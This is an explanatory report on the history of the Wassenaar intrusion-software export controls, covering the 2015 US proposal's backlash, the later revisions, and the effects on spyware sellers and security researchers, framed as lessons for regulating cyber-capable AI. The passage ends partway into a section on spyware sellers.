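# Lessons from the 2015 intrusion software backlash for controlling cyber-capable AI

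## What were the 2013 controls on intrusion software meant to stop?

The 2013 controls on intrusion software were a response to Western firms selling spyware to governments that used it on journalists and dissidents. These sales came to light between 2011 and 2013. The controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty states on which arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to put under national export control. In December 2013 it adopted the term "intrusion software" for software that evades or defeats a device's protections in order to take data or change how a program runs. The controls became notorious in 2015, when security professionals fiercely opposed the first American proposal to put them into force.

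### The spyware trade

FinFisher was a set of surveillance tools that the British company Gamma International marketed to governments. In April and May 2012, Bahraini pro-democracy activists received emails about the unrest in their country, with attachments disguised as pictures or documents that installed a hidden program when opened. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, analyzed the samples and reported in *From Bahrain With Love* (2012) that the program collected keystrokes, screenshots, passwords and Skype audio, and sent them to an internet address belonging to Bahrain's main telecommunications company. The program also contained separate code to evade different antivirus products. The targets included a London-based human rights activist and an American citizen who owned petrol stations in Alabama, according to Privacy International's *British spyware used to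 target Bahraini activists*.

Citizen Lab said only that the evidence was consistent with FinSpy, the part of FinFisher that takes over a computer. Firmer evidence came from a leak of the company's support correspondence. The Intercept's *Leaked Files German Spy Company Helped Bahrain Track Arab Spring Protesters* (2014) includes a November 2011 message in which a customer in Bahrain reported having 30 "target licenses", all in use.

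The Milan firm Hacking Team sold a similar product, Remote Control System. *Backdoors are Forever* (Marquis-Boire, 2012) describes two attacks that used it in July 2012. In the first, someone sent a message through the contact page of Mamfakinch, a Moroccan news site often critical of the government. The message hinted at a scandal and linked to a file carrying the spyware. Ten days later Ahmed Mansoor, a blogger in the United Arab Emirates who had spent much of 2011 in prison for insulting the country's rulers, opened what looked like a Word document. The file used a flaw in Microsoft Office to install the spyware, and somebody then got into his email. Hacking Team sold the system only to governments, and its later targets included Ethiopian journalists in the Washington area, according to Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team's Untraceable Spyware* (2015).

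Existing export law was poorly suited to this trade. Marquis-Boire noted that, after the Bahrain findings, the British government said its controls on cryptography applied to FinSpy. Officials could therefore control FinSpy's export, but only because it used encryption, as a great deal of harmless software also did.

Human rights groups campaigned for two years, helped by leaked sales brochures and press investigations, before Wassenaar adopted the controls. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* traces the intrusion software entries to a British proposal. A French proposal produced a separate control on equipment that monitors internet traffic across whole networks. But the subject of the British proposal sounded military: "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)".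 iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reported that the British export authority cited both human rights and national security when it later explained the controls to companies.

From the beginning, the controls were meant both to keep spyware away from repressive police forces and to keep attack tools away from hostile states and criminals. The Arrangement was better suited to the second purpose. It recommends that states weigh human rights before they export conventional weapons, but *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) points out that it has no such recommendation for dual-use goods. Listing a product therefore meant that an official would look at the sale, but whether the official would refuse it depended on each country's law and inclination.

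### From an international list to a licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement's participants, 41 states in 2013 and 42 now, meet once a year to revise their lists of munitions and dual-use goods, and all of them must agree to any change. The Arrangement replaced COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that COCOM's members could review and block one another's sales, a power Wassenaar's participants do not have.

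A new entry on the Wassenaar list doesn't bind companies until a state puts it into national law, which can take months or years. The European Union added the intrusion software entries to its own list in 2014. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its law refers to the list "as periodically updated", so changes take effect there at once, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. In the United States, adopting new entries is the job of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers dual-use export rules.

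Once a national rule exists, the exporter must classify its product by comparing it with the entries on the national list. Each American entry has a number. For example, 4D004 now covers software that generates, controls or delivers intrusion software. If the product matches an entry that requires a licence for the destination, the exporter applies for one, and officials consider who the buyer is and what the buyer is likely to do with the product. A licence exception removes the need to apply by giving standing permission for a defined kind of export, such as the work tools a consultant takes abroad on a laptop. The American rules do not cover published software and technology.

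A company that exports without a required licence breaks the law, though prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. Most export control systems also have a "catch-all" power that lets the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted product needs a licence.

American law adds a rule that applies even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code or technical know-how to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. A software company with international staff can therefore need a licence to share controlled code or know-how in internal meetings.

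### What the states defined and what they controlled

The 2013 definition has two parts, and software must satisfy both. First, the software must be "specially designed or modified" either to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep a computer from running code it should not run. Second, the software must extract or modify data, modify "the standard execution path" of a program so that it carries out "externally provided instructions", or do both. A note excludes several kinds of product, including debuggers (tools for examining a program as it runs), copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track their own devices.

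The states defined intrusion software, then controlled items with a specified relationship to it rather than the software itself. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson went through the catalogues of both spyware companies to show which products the controls covered.

| Item | Status in 2013 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software itself | Defined, not controlled | The FinSpy and Remote Control System programs on a victim's device |
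| Systems and equipment to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it (entry 4.A.5) | Controlled | FinFly ISP and Hacking Team's Network Injector, which infect targets over a network |
| Software for the same purposes (entry 4.D.4) | Controlled | FinSpy Agent and RCS Console, with which an operator runs the spyware |
| Technology for developing intrusion software (entry 4.E.1.c) | Controlled | Technical schematics and technical assistance |

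The drafters had practical reasons for not controlling the malware itself. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly send one another malware samples, often across borders, and officials involved in the negotiations said that such a control would get in the way, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. A British export official gave two further reasons in a slide presentation, Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Intrusion software is hard to list because each instance is different. Any infected device could also be an export violation, so a victim who carried an infected laptop through an airport might be breaking the law.

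A government customer of a company like Hacking Team needs the console, servers and delivery equipment as well as the program that ends up on the victim's phone, and it needs the supplier's help to keep them working. Controlling the supporting equipment therefore made sense for this kind of company, because the control would cover the sale.

The entry on technology differs from the others because it covers the development of intrusion software directly, with no delivery system in between. A person could therefore send finished intrusion software abroad without a licence but need one to explain how to write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later read its own version of the rule in much the same way. Its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) places exploits, the attack code itself, outside the controlled entries but keeps unpublished technology for developing them inside, apart from exemptions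 added by later amendments.

People also disagreed about what the other entries covered. Officials told Privacy International that they had never meant to cover legitimate security research tools, and the group understood that exploits for undisclosed flaws would not be controlled either. Yet the British official's slides list penetration testing software as a controlled item, next to malware toolkits for the police, and exempt only open-source tools. Bromley and Brockmann report that some governments have since indicated that exploits are covered too. The scope of the entries depended heavily on the words "specially designed", which are supposed to limit a control to items made for the controlled purpose. Most countries had not defined the phrase.

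### One flaw in a web browser

Suppose a web browser miscalculates how much memory it needs to display a certain kind of image. A malformed image then makes the browser write data over memory that holds something else. A flaw like this, which lets someone make software do what its owner does not want, is called a vulnerability. At first nobody can tell how much it matters, because many bugs of this sort only make the program crash.

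An exploit is code or a technique that makes use of the flaw. Here it could be a web page with an image that overwrites memory in a way that makes the browser run instructions hidden in the page. Modern systems make this harder by refusing to run data as code, shuffling the locations of things in memory, and confining the browser to a "sandbox" with little access to the rest of the computer. A working exploit has to get around whichever of these defenses would stop the attack.

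Now suppose a bank hires a security firm to attack its systems before a criminal does. The firm opens the page on a clerk's computer to see whether an intruder could get from there to the payment records. This is penetration testing, and it differs from a criminal attack mainly because the bank has agreed to it. Whoever found the flaw should eventually report it to the people who can fix it, which is called vulnerability disclosure. In this case those people are the browser's maker, which may well be in another country. The report often includes a proof of concept, a small exploit that shows the flaw is real.

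A spyware company looking to exploit the same flaw would do nearly all the same work as the researcher. It would feed the browser malformed images until something broke, study the crash, work out how to use it to take control of the program, and find a way past the protections. The difference is in the last step, where the researcher's page conventionally does something harmless, such as opening the computer's calculator, and the company's page installs spyware.

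Reporting a crash is sometimes enough, but a software maker with a long queue of bugs has to know which ones an attacker could use. A working exploit settles that question where an argument may not. It also lets the maker check that a repair has closed the attacker's route and not just removed one symptom. According to *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016), security professionals told the US government in 2015 that they build their proofs of concept with the same tools that a hacker uses to design an attack.

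If the calculator demonstration gets past the browser's protections, it fits the 2013 definition of intrusion software because it defeats protective countermeasures and makes a program carry out instructions from outside. Under the two-step structure, the researcher could still send the demonstration to the browser's maker without a licence, but the tool that generated it and an unpublished explanation of how to build it fell within or close to the controlled entries.

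*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argues that the problem extended beyond exploits, because changing a program's execution path is an everyday technique. Its examples include Detours, a Microsoft library for patching and monitoring software, and BlackIce, an early personal firewall. Anderson read the definition more narrowly and concluded that it did not cover BlackIce. The first half of the definition supports Anderson's reading, since a product must also evade monitoring or defeat protections. That requirement does not exempt the researcher with the browser flaw, though, because the exploit has to do one of those things to work.

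Bratus and colleagues proposed to define the target as software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of the user or administrator. That definition would cover FinSpy but not the calculator demonstration. It would also exclude a tool built to wreck a computer rather than spy on it. That gap might have been acceptable in a control aimed only at surveillance of dissidents, but it was serious in one also meant to reach "offensive cyber tools".

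The episode comes up in debates about AI because general-purpose models can now find vulnerabilities and write exploits, for both defenders and attackers. Officials who want to limit that ability, as the United States did when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, have to separate defenders from attackers, which the 2013 drafters also tried to do.

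## Why was the 2015 US proposal withdrawn?

The Commerce Department withdrew its 2015 proposal because it would have required licences for much routine computer defence work, and nearly everyone who commented objected. Some of the problems came from the 2013 Wassenaar definition, which the United States copied. The rest arose because BIS removed exemptions that the international text allowed. The companies that testified to Congress blamed Wassenaar, while human rights groups thought BIS could still write a good domestic rule.

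### What BIS proposed

BIS published the proposal on 20 May 2015 and invited comments until 20 July (Federal Register, 2015). It covered what BIS called "cybersecurity items", most of which were the systems, software and technology in the 2013 entries. It also covered software for building such systems and, under a separate control, equipment that monitors traffic across whole networks. BIS stated that the entries included penetration testing products and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices", which describes much of what a security company does.

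Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS withheld almost all of the licence exceptions that often soften such a requirement, keeping only a narrow one for exports to or on behalf of the US government. Companies could not have used the exceptions for mass-market software, meaning products on general sale, or for encryption products. Many security tools contain encryption and relied on the encryption exception. BIS expected to make up for its loss by issuing broad licences for certain kinds of customers and destinations, but it did not say which.

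Officials would have looked favourably on applications to export to most foreign offices of American companies, to established commercial partners in listed countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have judged other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors.

Under the proposal, BIS would by default have refused applications for products with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides itself or another program by altering what the operating system reports about files and running programs. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Applicants would have had to explain how their product excluded both, or declare that it did not, and BIS could have asked for the relevant source code.

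BIS wrote that it did not know what impact the rule would have. It asked companies how many extra licences they would need, how many of these would be for deemed exports, and whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. The law did not require it to ask, and it usually published Wassenaar changes as final rules. Kevin Wolf, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the Commerce Department had become worried while drafting the rule, above all about the entry on technology for developing intrusion software (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016).

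### One flaw and its paperwork

Suppose the researcher who found the browser flaw works at an American university, supervises a student from India, and wants the browser's maker in Norway to fix it. BIS published answers to frequently asked questions while the comment period was open, and Sergey Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, quoted and annotated them in a comment on the proposal. The answers show how officials interpreted the proposal at most of the steps below.

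| Step | Would the researcher need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Find the flaw by feeding the browser malformed images | No. Research alone exports nothing |
| Write a proof that an attacker could exploit it | No. Nothing has left the country |
| Tell the student what causes the crash | No. BIS left information about a flaw and its causes uncontrolled |
| Show the student how to get past the browser's protections reliably | Yes, as a deemed export to India, unless the material is public or meant for publication |
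| Send the proof to the company in Norway | No. BIS did not control exploits themselves |
| Explain to the company how to develop the exploit | Probably, unless the researcher expects the explanation to become public |
| Send the unpublished tool that generated the exploit, so that the company can test its repair | Yes, if the researcher built the tool for that purpose, with a likely refusal if it supports zero-day exploits |
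| Present the whole method at an open conference | No. The rules do not cover published information |

A single conversation can cross the line between the third and fourth rows. A student who asks why the browser crashes will next ask what an attacker could do with the crash, and at some point in the answer the teacher moves from an uncontrolled subject to a controlled one.

Even more oddly, the researcher could publish the exploit without a licence but might need one to explain it to the only company able to fix the browser. Good practice is usually to give the maker time to prepare a repair before anyone else learns the details. On BIS's reading, a researcher who planned to publish after the repair would not have needed a licence to tell the maker, so the problem was narrower than some critics suggested. It still affected anyone bound by a confidentiality agreement. Bratus's group had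 studied devices for electricity networks under such agreements because it had no other way to get access to the devices. Bratus also pointed out that some flaws should never become public, such as those in old industrial systems whose owners have few ways to protect them.

Under BIS's answers, the researcher could send the company the code without the explanation. Bratus replied that the company would then have to rediscover what the researcher already knew, and might block only that demonstration without fixing the underlying flaw.

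### What the commenters objected to

BIS received 264 public comments, according to *Wassenaar* (2016), the transcript of a House Oversight Committee hearing on the proposal. Wolf testified there that virtually all of them were negative. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) later put the total at almost 300.

BIS had said that it knew of no defensive products covered by the rule except penetration testing tools, and it asked for examples. Bratus supplied several. Antivirus companies run captured malware in a "sandbox", a sealed environment for observing it, and the sandbox has to communicate with the malware to be useful. Security courses have students attack deliberately vulnerable programs, and need software to deliver those attacks. Cisco, the network equipment company, had released a tool that exploited a flaw in some ransomware so that victims could extract the key and recover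 their files. Bratus considered this tool a classic exploit that met every part of the definition of intrusion software. Like other exploits, the tool itself would not have needed a licence, but software specially built to deliver it would have.

All these examples arise because the definition describes common programming techniques, a weakness that Bratus and colleagues had found in 2014. Bratus made the same complaint about the word "rootkit". Antivirus products also intercept and alter the operating system, and Bratus thought that their techniques would often look the same as those of malware. The term "zero-day" was also imprecise, since a flaw may be new to its victim but already known to others. BIS's answer assumed an offensive purpose, stating that a controlled product with either capability was "presumed to be offensive by design".

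Bratus's other main concern was the proposal's effect on people. Many graduate students in Bratus's research group were foreign nationals, and the exemption for published research did not help them because their work with companies often fell under confidentiality agreements. Public talks at security conferences were also exempt, but the paid training courses that speakers give alongside the conferences might not be, because they consist of several days of unpublished instruction for a small class.

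Robert Graham, who created the early firewall BlackICE, sent BIS a comment and posted it on the blog Errata Security. Graham was writing a DNS server, ordinary internet software that turns website names into numerical addresses. Attackers sometimes hide commands to their malware in DNS traffic. Because any DNS server can carry those commands, Graham concluded that the rules appeared to cover this one. Graham had not yet decided whether to publish the code, so taking it abroad on a laptop looked like a felony.

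That reading stretches the text, since a DNS server is not "specially designed" to communicate with intrusion software just because an attacker can use it that way. But Graham wrote that after two months of reading BIS's answers and consulting lawyers, the industry still could not tell what the rules meant. A programmer facing that uncertainty may well cancel the trip or drop the project, whatever a court would eventually have decided.

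Graham also argued that clarification was hopeless, because offensive and defensive tools are the same and only their users differ. This is true of Graham's own program masscan, which people use to find vulnerable machines on large networks, whether to repair or attack them, but much less true of the console police use to manage their spyware targets.

Large companies estimated how many more export licences they would need. Symantec, which made antivirus software, needed fewer than a dozen at the time. Its vice president Cheri McGuire told the House Oversight Committee that the proposal would have required at least 1,000 more, and that the company had stopped counting. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google's legal and security teams, estimated that Google would need "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands". They thought the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems, instant messages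 and even some in-person conversations. BIS had said that the rule would not control information about a vulnerability, but Google's lawyers believed that such information would sometimes count as controlled technology.

Neither company showed how it reached its figure, and both had an interest in a high one. Google's was also a wide range, with an upper end about ten times its lower end. Even so, BIS had asked for these estimates and had none of its own. It put the time to fill in an application at 58 minutes, while McGuire said Symantec took six months on average to prepare one. The 58 minutes covered only the form, and most of the six months presumably went on the classification and legal work behind it, which is where the cost to a company lies.

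Google asked for a standing licence exception for anyone reporting a bug to the maker, freedom to share information with its own engineers wherever they work, and a simple flowchart showing when a licence was needed. It also wanted the Wassenaar members to change the controls themselves at their December 2015 meeting.

### The case for some control

The government's stated aim was much narrower than the text of its proposal. Wolf named the French company Vupen, Hacking Team and the maker of FinFisher as examples of the sellers the control was meant to cover. Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation to Wassenaar, told the hearing that negotiators had in mind purpose-built suites for taking data from a system, or changing it, without the owner's knowledge. "That is what we thought we controlled," Ganzer said. Before agreeing to the control, officials had shown the idea to the Commerce Department's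 industry advisers, who raised no objection. Wolf told the hearing that everyone had expected the control to affect very few products.

Human rights groups supported that aim but criticised the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, three other organisations and Collin Anderson filed a joint submission, *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (Anderson, 2015). Leaked files from the spyware seller Hacking Team had just strengthened the case for oversight by showing that its customers included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. Lawsuits against surveillance companies had drawn publicity but had rarely given victims any redress. The groups did not expect export controls to end the spyware trade, but they thought a licence requirement would at least make sellers disclose their customers and give the government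 a clear way to punish those who broke the rules.

Their proposed repairs turned on the identity of the buyer:

- BIS should restore the exception for mass-market software, because spyware companies sell expensive systems to a small number of governments and not to the public.
- It should free defensive tools that go to customers outside government.
- It should control technology for developing intrusion software only when the recipient is a government or the use is military or police work.
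- It should delete the language on rootkits and zero-day exploits. Researchers often disclose a new flaw by releasing a module for a penetration testing product, so the maker of such a product cannot promise to exclude zero-days.

In the browser case, these changes would remove the need for every licence in the table, since neither the student nor the Norwegian company is a government. A sale of FinSpy to Bahrain would still need a licence. The groups wanted stricter rules than BIS had proposed for the products that remained controlled. They opposed favourable review even for allied governments and asked officials to refuse licences by default when the buyer had a record of abuse. They also wanted officials to read a product's sales brochures, because marketing software to police forces for surveillance shows its intended use.

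A rule based on the buyer has its own gaps. The groups recognised that a state can buy through a telephone company it controls, so they asked BIS to widen its definition of a government customer. They were also content to leave criminal hackers to other laws. That made sense for a human rights control, but it gave up part of the purpose of the 2013 entries, which was to keep attack tools from hostile groups of any kind.

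The government's best defence came from Vann Van Diepen of the State Department, who told the hearing that 31 of Wassenaar's 41 members had already put the control into force, and that most had applied it for over a year "without apparent controversy". This suggested that American critics might be overreacting. Iain Mulholland of VMware, a large software company, replied that the other countries had no comparable software industry to harm. The submission from Anderson and the co-signers answered more precisely that the Wassenaar text exempts mass-market software and other countries had kept that exemption, so BIS was proposing a stricter rule than its partners were applying. The deemed export rule widened the difference because it treated conversations inside American offices as exports.

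### Predicted harm and observed harm

The American proposal never took effect, so the licence estimates from Symantec and Google were forecasts, as were the scenarios that Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft described to the hearing. In one, a German company waited weeks for American investigators to obtain a licence while an intruder remained in its network. Any observed harm had to come from countries that had already adopted the controls, or from companies acting in anticipation of the American rule.

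The best-documented case is Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrated new attacks on phones. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative bought the flaws and immediately passed the details to the manufacturers. In September 2015 the contest's organiser announced that HP had pulled out, and Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called this the first "bona fide research casualty" of the new Wassenaar wording.

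HP withdrew its sponsorship of the hacking contest in Japan because of that country's version of the controls. Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, told Threatpost that the company saw no clear way to get licences fast enough for a live contest. In its public statement, quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP blamed the complexity of obtaining "real-time import/export licenses" in Wassenaar countries generally. But it still planned to take part in the next contest in Vancouver. Canada's rules were based on the same international text as Japan's, though Timpe and Ruiu both found them much clearer.

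The harm was real but limited. HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice, a figure that Timpe would not confirm but Ruiu insisted was no joke. Ruiu looked for other sponsors to keep the contest going. The Zero Day Initiative returned to the same Tokyo conference two years later with more than $500,000 in prizes, as *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced that August. The return did not depend on Wassenaar's exemption for vulnerability disclosure, which was not published until that December.

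Other evidence from the period is thinner. McGuire testified that Symantec was holding up a product it had already released in one country while its lawyers decided what to do. McGuire also said other American companies were following legal advice to withdraw from international research, but did not name them.

Mulholland gave a real counterexample from the previous year. A researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, had reported a flaw to VMware and supplied exploit code. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and its developers in India wrote the fix. Mulholland counted four cross-border licences that this would have required, plus several more for foreign employees in American offices. The count looks too high for the American draft, which required no licence for Canada and didn't control the exploit. A more serious problem for the argument is that the European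 Union had added the controls to its list in 2014, and the report from Poland still arrived. Perhaps European authorities read the text narrowly, or perhaps the researcher had never heard of it. Neither explanation would have reassured a company with a compliance department, which is why the controls affected large firms such as HP and Symantec before small ones.

### How the proposal ended

In late July 2015, about ten weeks after publishing the proposal, the Commerce Department indicated that it would withdraw the text and write a new version. This left the basic dispute open, because a new American text could restore exceptions, as Anderson and the co-signers wanted, but could not change what other countries required of people reporting flaws to American companies. Asked at the hearing whether an exemption for transfers within a company would be enough, Mulholland said no, because VMware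 needed information from researchers everywhere. The company witnesses and their trade association all asked the government to go back to Wassenaar.

Officials were reluctant to seek a change to the control. Any change needed the consent of all 41 members, and Van Diepen expected those already applying the control to ask why only the Americans had a problem with it. He also worried about setting a precedent, since the United States relies on other countries to keep their promises on nuclear, chemical and missile exports.

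Members of Congress also opposed the proposed rule. In December 2015, Representatives Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Jim Langevin, a Democrat, wrote to the president's national security adviser, Susan Rice, warning that the controls could seriously hinder national security. Another 125 members signed the letter. Members also objected that the rule would obstruct companies from sharing information about cyber threats, which Congress had just passed a law to encourage. At the joint hearing on 12 January 2016, McCaul called the intrusion software language "simply unworkable".

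The administration was divided too. Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security, which helps defend civilian networks, told the hearing that the agencies should re-examine the merits of the rule. Wolf promised only that the government would not adopt the rule as proposed. BIS had not published a second draft by then, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Uncertain Fate of Cybersecurity Export Rule Following Congressional Inquiry*.

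Later in 2016 the government gave up on amending its own text and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the controls. The talks continued into 2017, and the United States had no intrusion software rule in force until March 2022. In the meantime, existing US encryption controls covered many of the same products, though they had not been written to control spyware.

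## Did the revised controls protect defenders and restrain spyware sellers?

The revised controls removed most of the licence requirements that had alarmed defenders in 2015, but did much less to restrain spyware sellers. The Wassenaar states narrowed the international text in 2017. The United States then wrote its own rule with a broad exception for security work, which has been in force since March 2022. Spyware companies kept finding governments that would license their sales or didn't require a licence. An American blacklist that did not depend on the definition of intrusion software hurt them most.

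### What the Wassenaar states changed

In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told companies that the United States had asked Wassenaar to delete the control on technology for developing intrusion software (Hall). That control could have required a licence to explain an exploit to the company fixing the flaw. But the other members would not agree to narrower language that December (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Lawmakers from both parties urged the new Trump administration to keep trying.

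In June 2016, the American delegation brought two experts from outside government into the technical meetings to help clarify wording that might disrupt internet defence. They were Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who founded Luta Security, and Iain Mulholland, who had testified to Congress for VMware. Moussouris described the work in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill. She warned that under the old text, export paperwork could have delayed the response to the 2017 WannaCry worm by days or weeks. However, many countries were applying that text when WannaCry struck, and she did not cite an actual delay.

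Wassenaar published the revised controls in December 2017. They kept the definition of intrusion software and changed what surrounded it.

The 2013 entries covered products specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software. The new text replaced those words with "command and control", the usual term for sending instructions to a program on a victim's device. The console that police use to run FinSpy sends such instructions. Malware can pass messages through Robert Graham's DNS server, but the server doesn't send it instructions. Products that generate or deliver intrusion software stayed on the list.

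The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or "cyber incident response". The text limits vulnerability disclosure to reporting a flaw to "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange. The disclosure exemption therefore covers a researcher who explains a browser exploit to the browser's maker so that it can be fixed, but not one who explains it to a colleague who only wants to learn from it. A further note preserves each government's right to check that exporters are complying.

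The states also exempted software that only delivers updates, if the system's owner or administrator authorises them and the updated software is not intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

Some people who welcomed the changes described them as broader than they were. CyberScoop reported, citing Moussouris, that researchers doing disclosure and incident response would no longer have to worry about licences to sell or share their tools abroad. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the relief for defenders who share the control software of botnets, networks of infected computers under one operator. But the new exemptions apply to technology, meaning technical know-how, and not to software. A defender could explain how a botnet's control software worked but might still need a licence to share a copy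 of it. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) points out that the notes also did not explicitly exclude penetration testing tools or exploits. National governments could decide whether to fill these gaps.

### The American rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its new rule in October 2021, and the rule took effect the following March. BIS titled its announcement *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), although the control's legal grounds are national security and anti-terrorism.

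The rule adopts the 2017 Wassenaar text and adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send controlled items to most of the world without a licence, except to certain recipients. Many of its limits refer to Country Group D, which lists countries that raise concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes.

| Recipient of a controlled tool | Licence needed? |
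|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Cuba | Yes |
| A government body of a Group D country | Yes, apart from limited sharing with police and national incident response teams in a few places, such as Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient in China, Russia or another country on the national security or arms embargo lists | Yes, unless it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or subsidiary of an American company, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
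| A foreign employee or student in the United States | No, unless the person is a national of an embargoed country or acts for a Group D government |
| Anyone else | No |

In every row, the exception is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator. This separates spyware from penetration testing, which the client has agreed to. Bratus and colleagues had proposed a similar test in 2014, but they wanted it in the definition of the software, whereas BIS applied it to the intended use. Read literally, the condition means an American company would need a licence to sell spyware even to the French police, since the company knows that suspects do not consent.

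BIS also addressed the human rights groups' concern about purchases through state-controlled telephone companies. The current text of eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* treats a telecommunications provider as a government body if the state holds a quarter of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board.

Under the revised controls, the researcher with the browser flaw needs none of the licences in the 2015 table. The explanation sent to the Norwegian company falls under the disclosure exemption even if it is never published, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its published answers. The licence exception covers the unpublished tool and the lesson for the Indian student, provided the student is not acting for a Group D government.

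Exports to other recipients can require a licence. The technology exemption applies to any recipient, so the researcher could explain the exploit to a Chinese state agency responsible for repairing the flaw, but would need a licence to send it the tool that generates the exploit. BIS gives the example of an American security professional invited to train a corporate partner's incident response team in a country on the national security list. The exception would cover the company's own staff, but the trainer would need a licence if local officials attended and received controlled items.

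Penetration testing products that contain working encryption generally stay under the older encryption rules, which have their own licence exception. In May 2022, BIS added the condition about unauthorised use to that exception for several kinds of attack and analysis tools. Without this change, a seller could have avoided the condition by adding encryption to the product.

### Defenders after the repair

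Only 12 people or organisations commented on the 2021 rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. Their objections, which BIS answered when it finalised the rule in the Federal Register (2022), were also narrower. Some said the exemptions left out information that researchers share to prevent attacks in general rather than to fix a particular flaw. BIS replied that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' techniques, was never subject to the controls.

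Software makers pay rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report flaws. One company complained that before discussing a reported bug with a stranger, it would have to find out whether that person worked for a foreign government. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because a Group D government could otherwise obtain controlled items through an intermediary.

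BIS expected the rule to produce 170 new licence applications a year nationwide, whereas in 2015 Symantec alone had forecast at least 1,000. The new estimate is rough. BIS took 120 of the applications from shipment records under existing categories, and derived the other 50 from national trade statistics and assumptions about the share of exports affected. It put the annual paperwork cost at $2,520, which one commenter called a gross underestimate, though nobody offered another figure. As in 2015, BIS did not include the cost of legal work in its estimate.

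That legal work is probably the main remaining burden. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and predicted that it would help with only a narrow subset of transactions. This seems too pessimistic because most destinations qualify. But a company may have to establish where the recipient is, who owns it, whom it works for and what it will do with the item before relying on the exception. A large company can build these checks into its procedures more easily than an independent researcher.

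Europe offers a better test of the original fears, because the EU had the unamended controls on its list from 2014. Its member states, which then included Britain, reported 7 licences for intrusion software systems in 2015, 25 in 2016 and 16 in 2017, according to figures that Bromley and Maletta compiled from the European Commission. The total was 48 in three years, whereas Google alone had expected to need thousands.

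Google's estimate was for the stricter American draft, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the company. A low number of licences can also mean that companies did not know about the control or that officials read it narrowly. Bromley and Maletta also found few licence applications for digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers. EU states reported only two in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU appeared to make such tools. Bromley and Maletta suggest that some products may fall below the control's technical thresholds.

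The figures also do not separate spyware systems from defenders' tools. Bromley and Maletta see signs, including in British guidance from 2015, that some governments use the controls to regulate advanced penetration testing products and exploits, so some of the 48 licences may have gone to security firms. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with predictions that the 2013 wording would itself halt defensive work. However, licence statistics omit research that people abandoned before applying, as HP did when it left the Tokyo contest.

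### Spyware sellers after the controls

A licence requirement stops only the sales that a government refuses. In 2017, EU states denied 13 applications for intrusion software systems, a large number compared with the 16 licences recorded that year. The published figures do not identify the buyers, so it is impossible to tell how many of these refusals protected journalists or dissidents.

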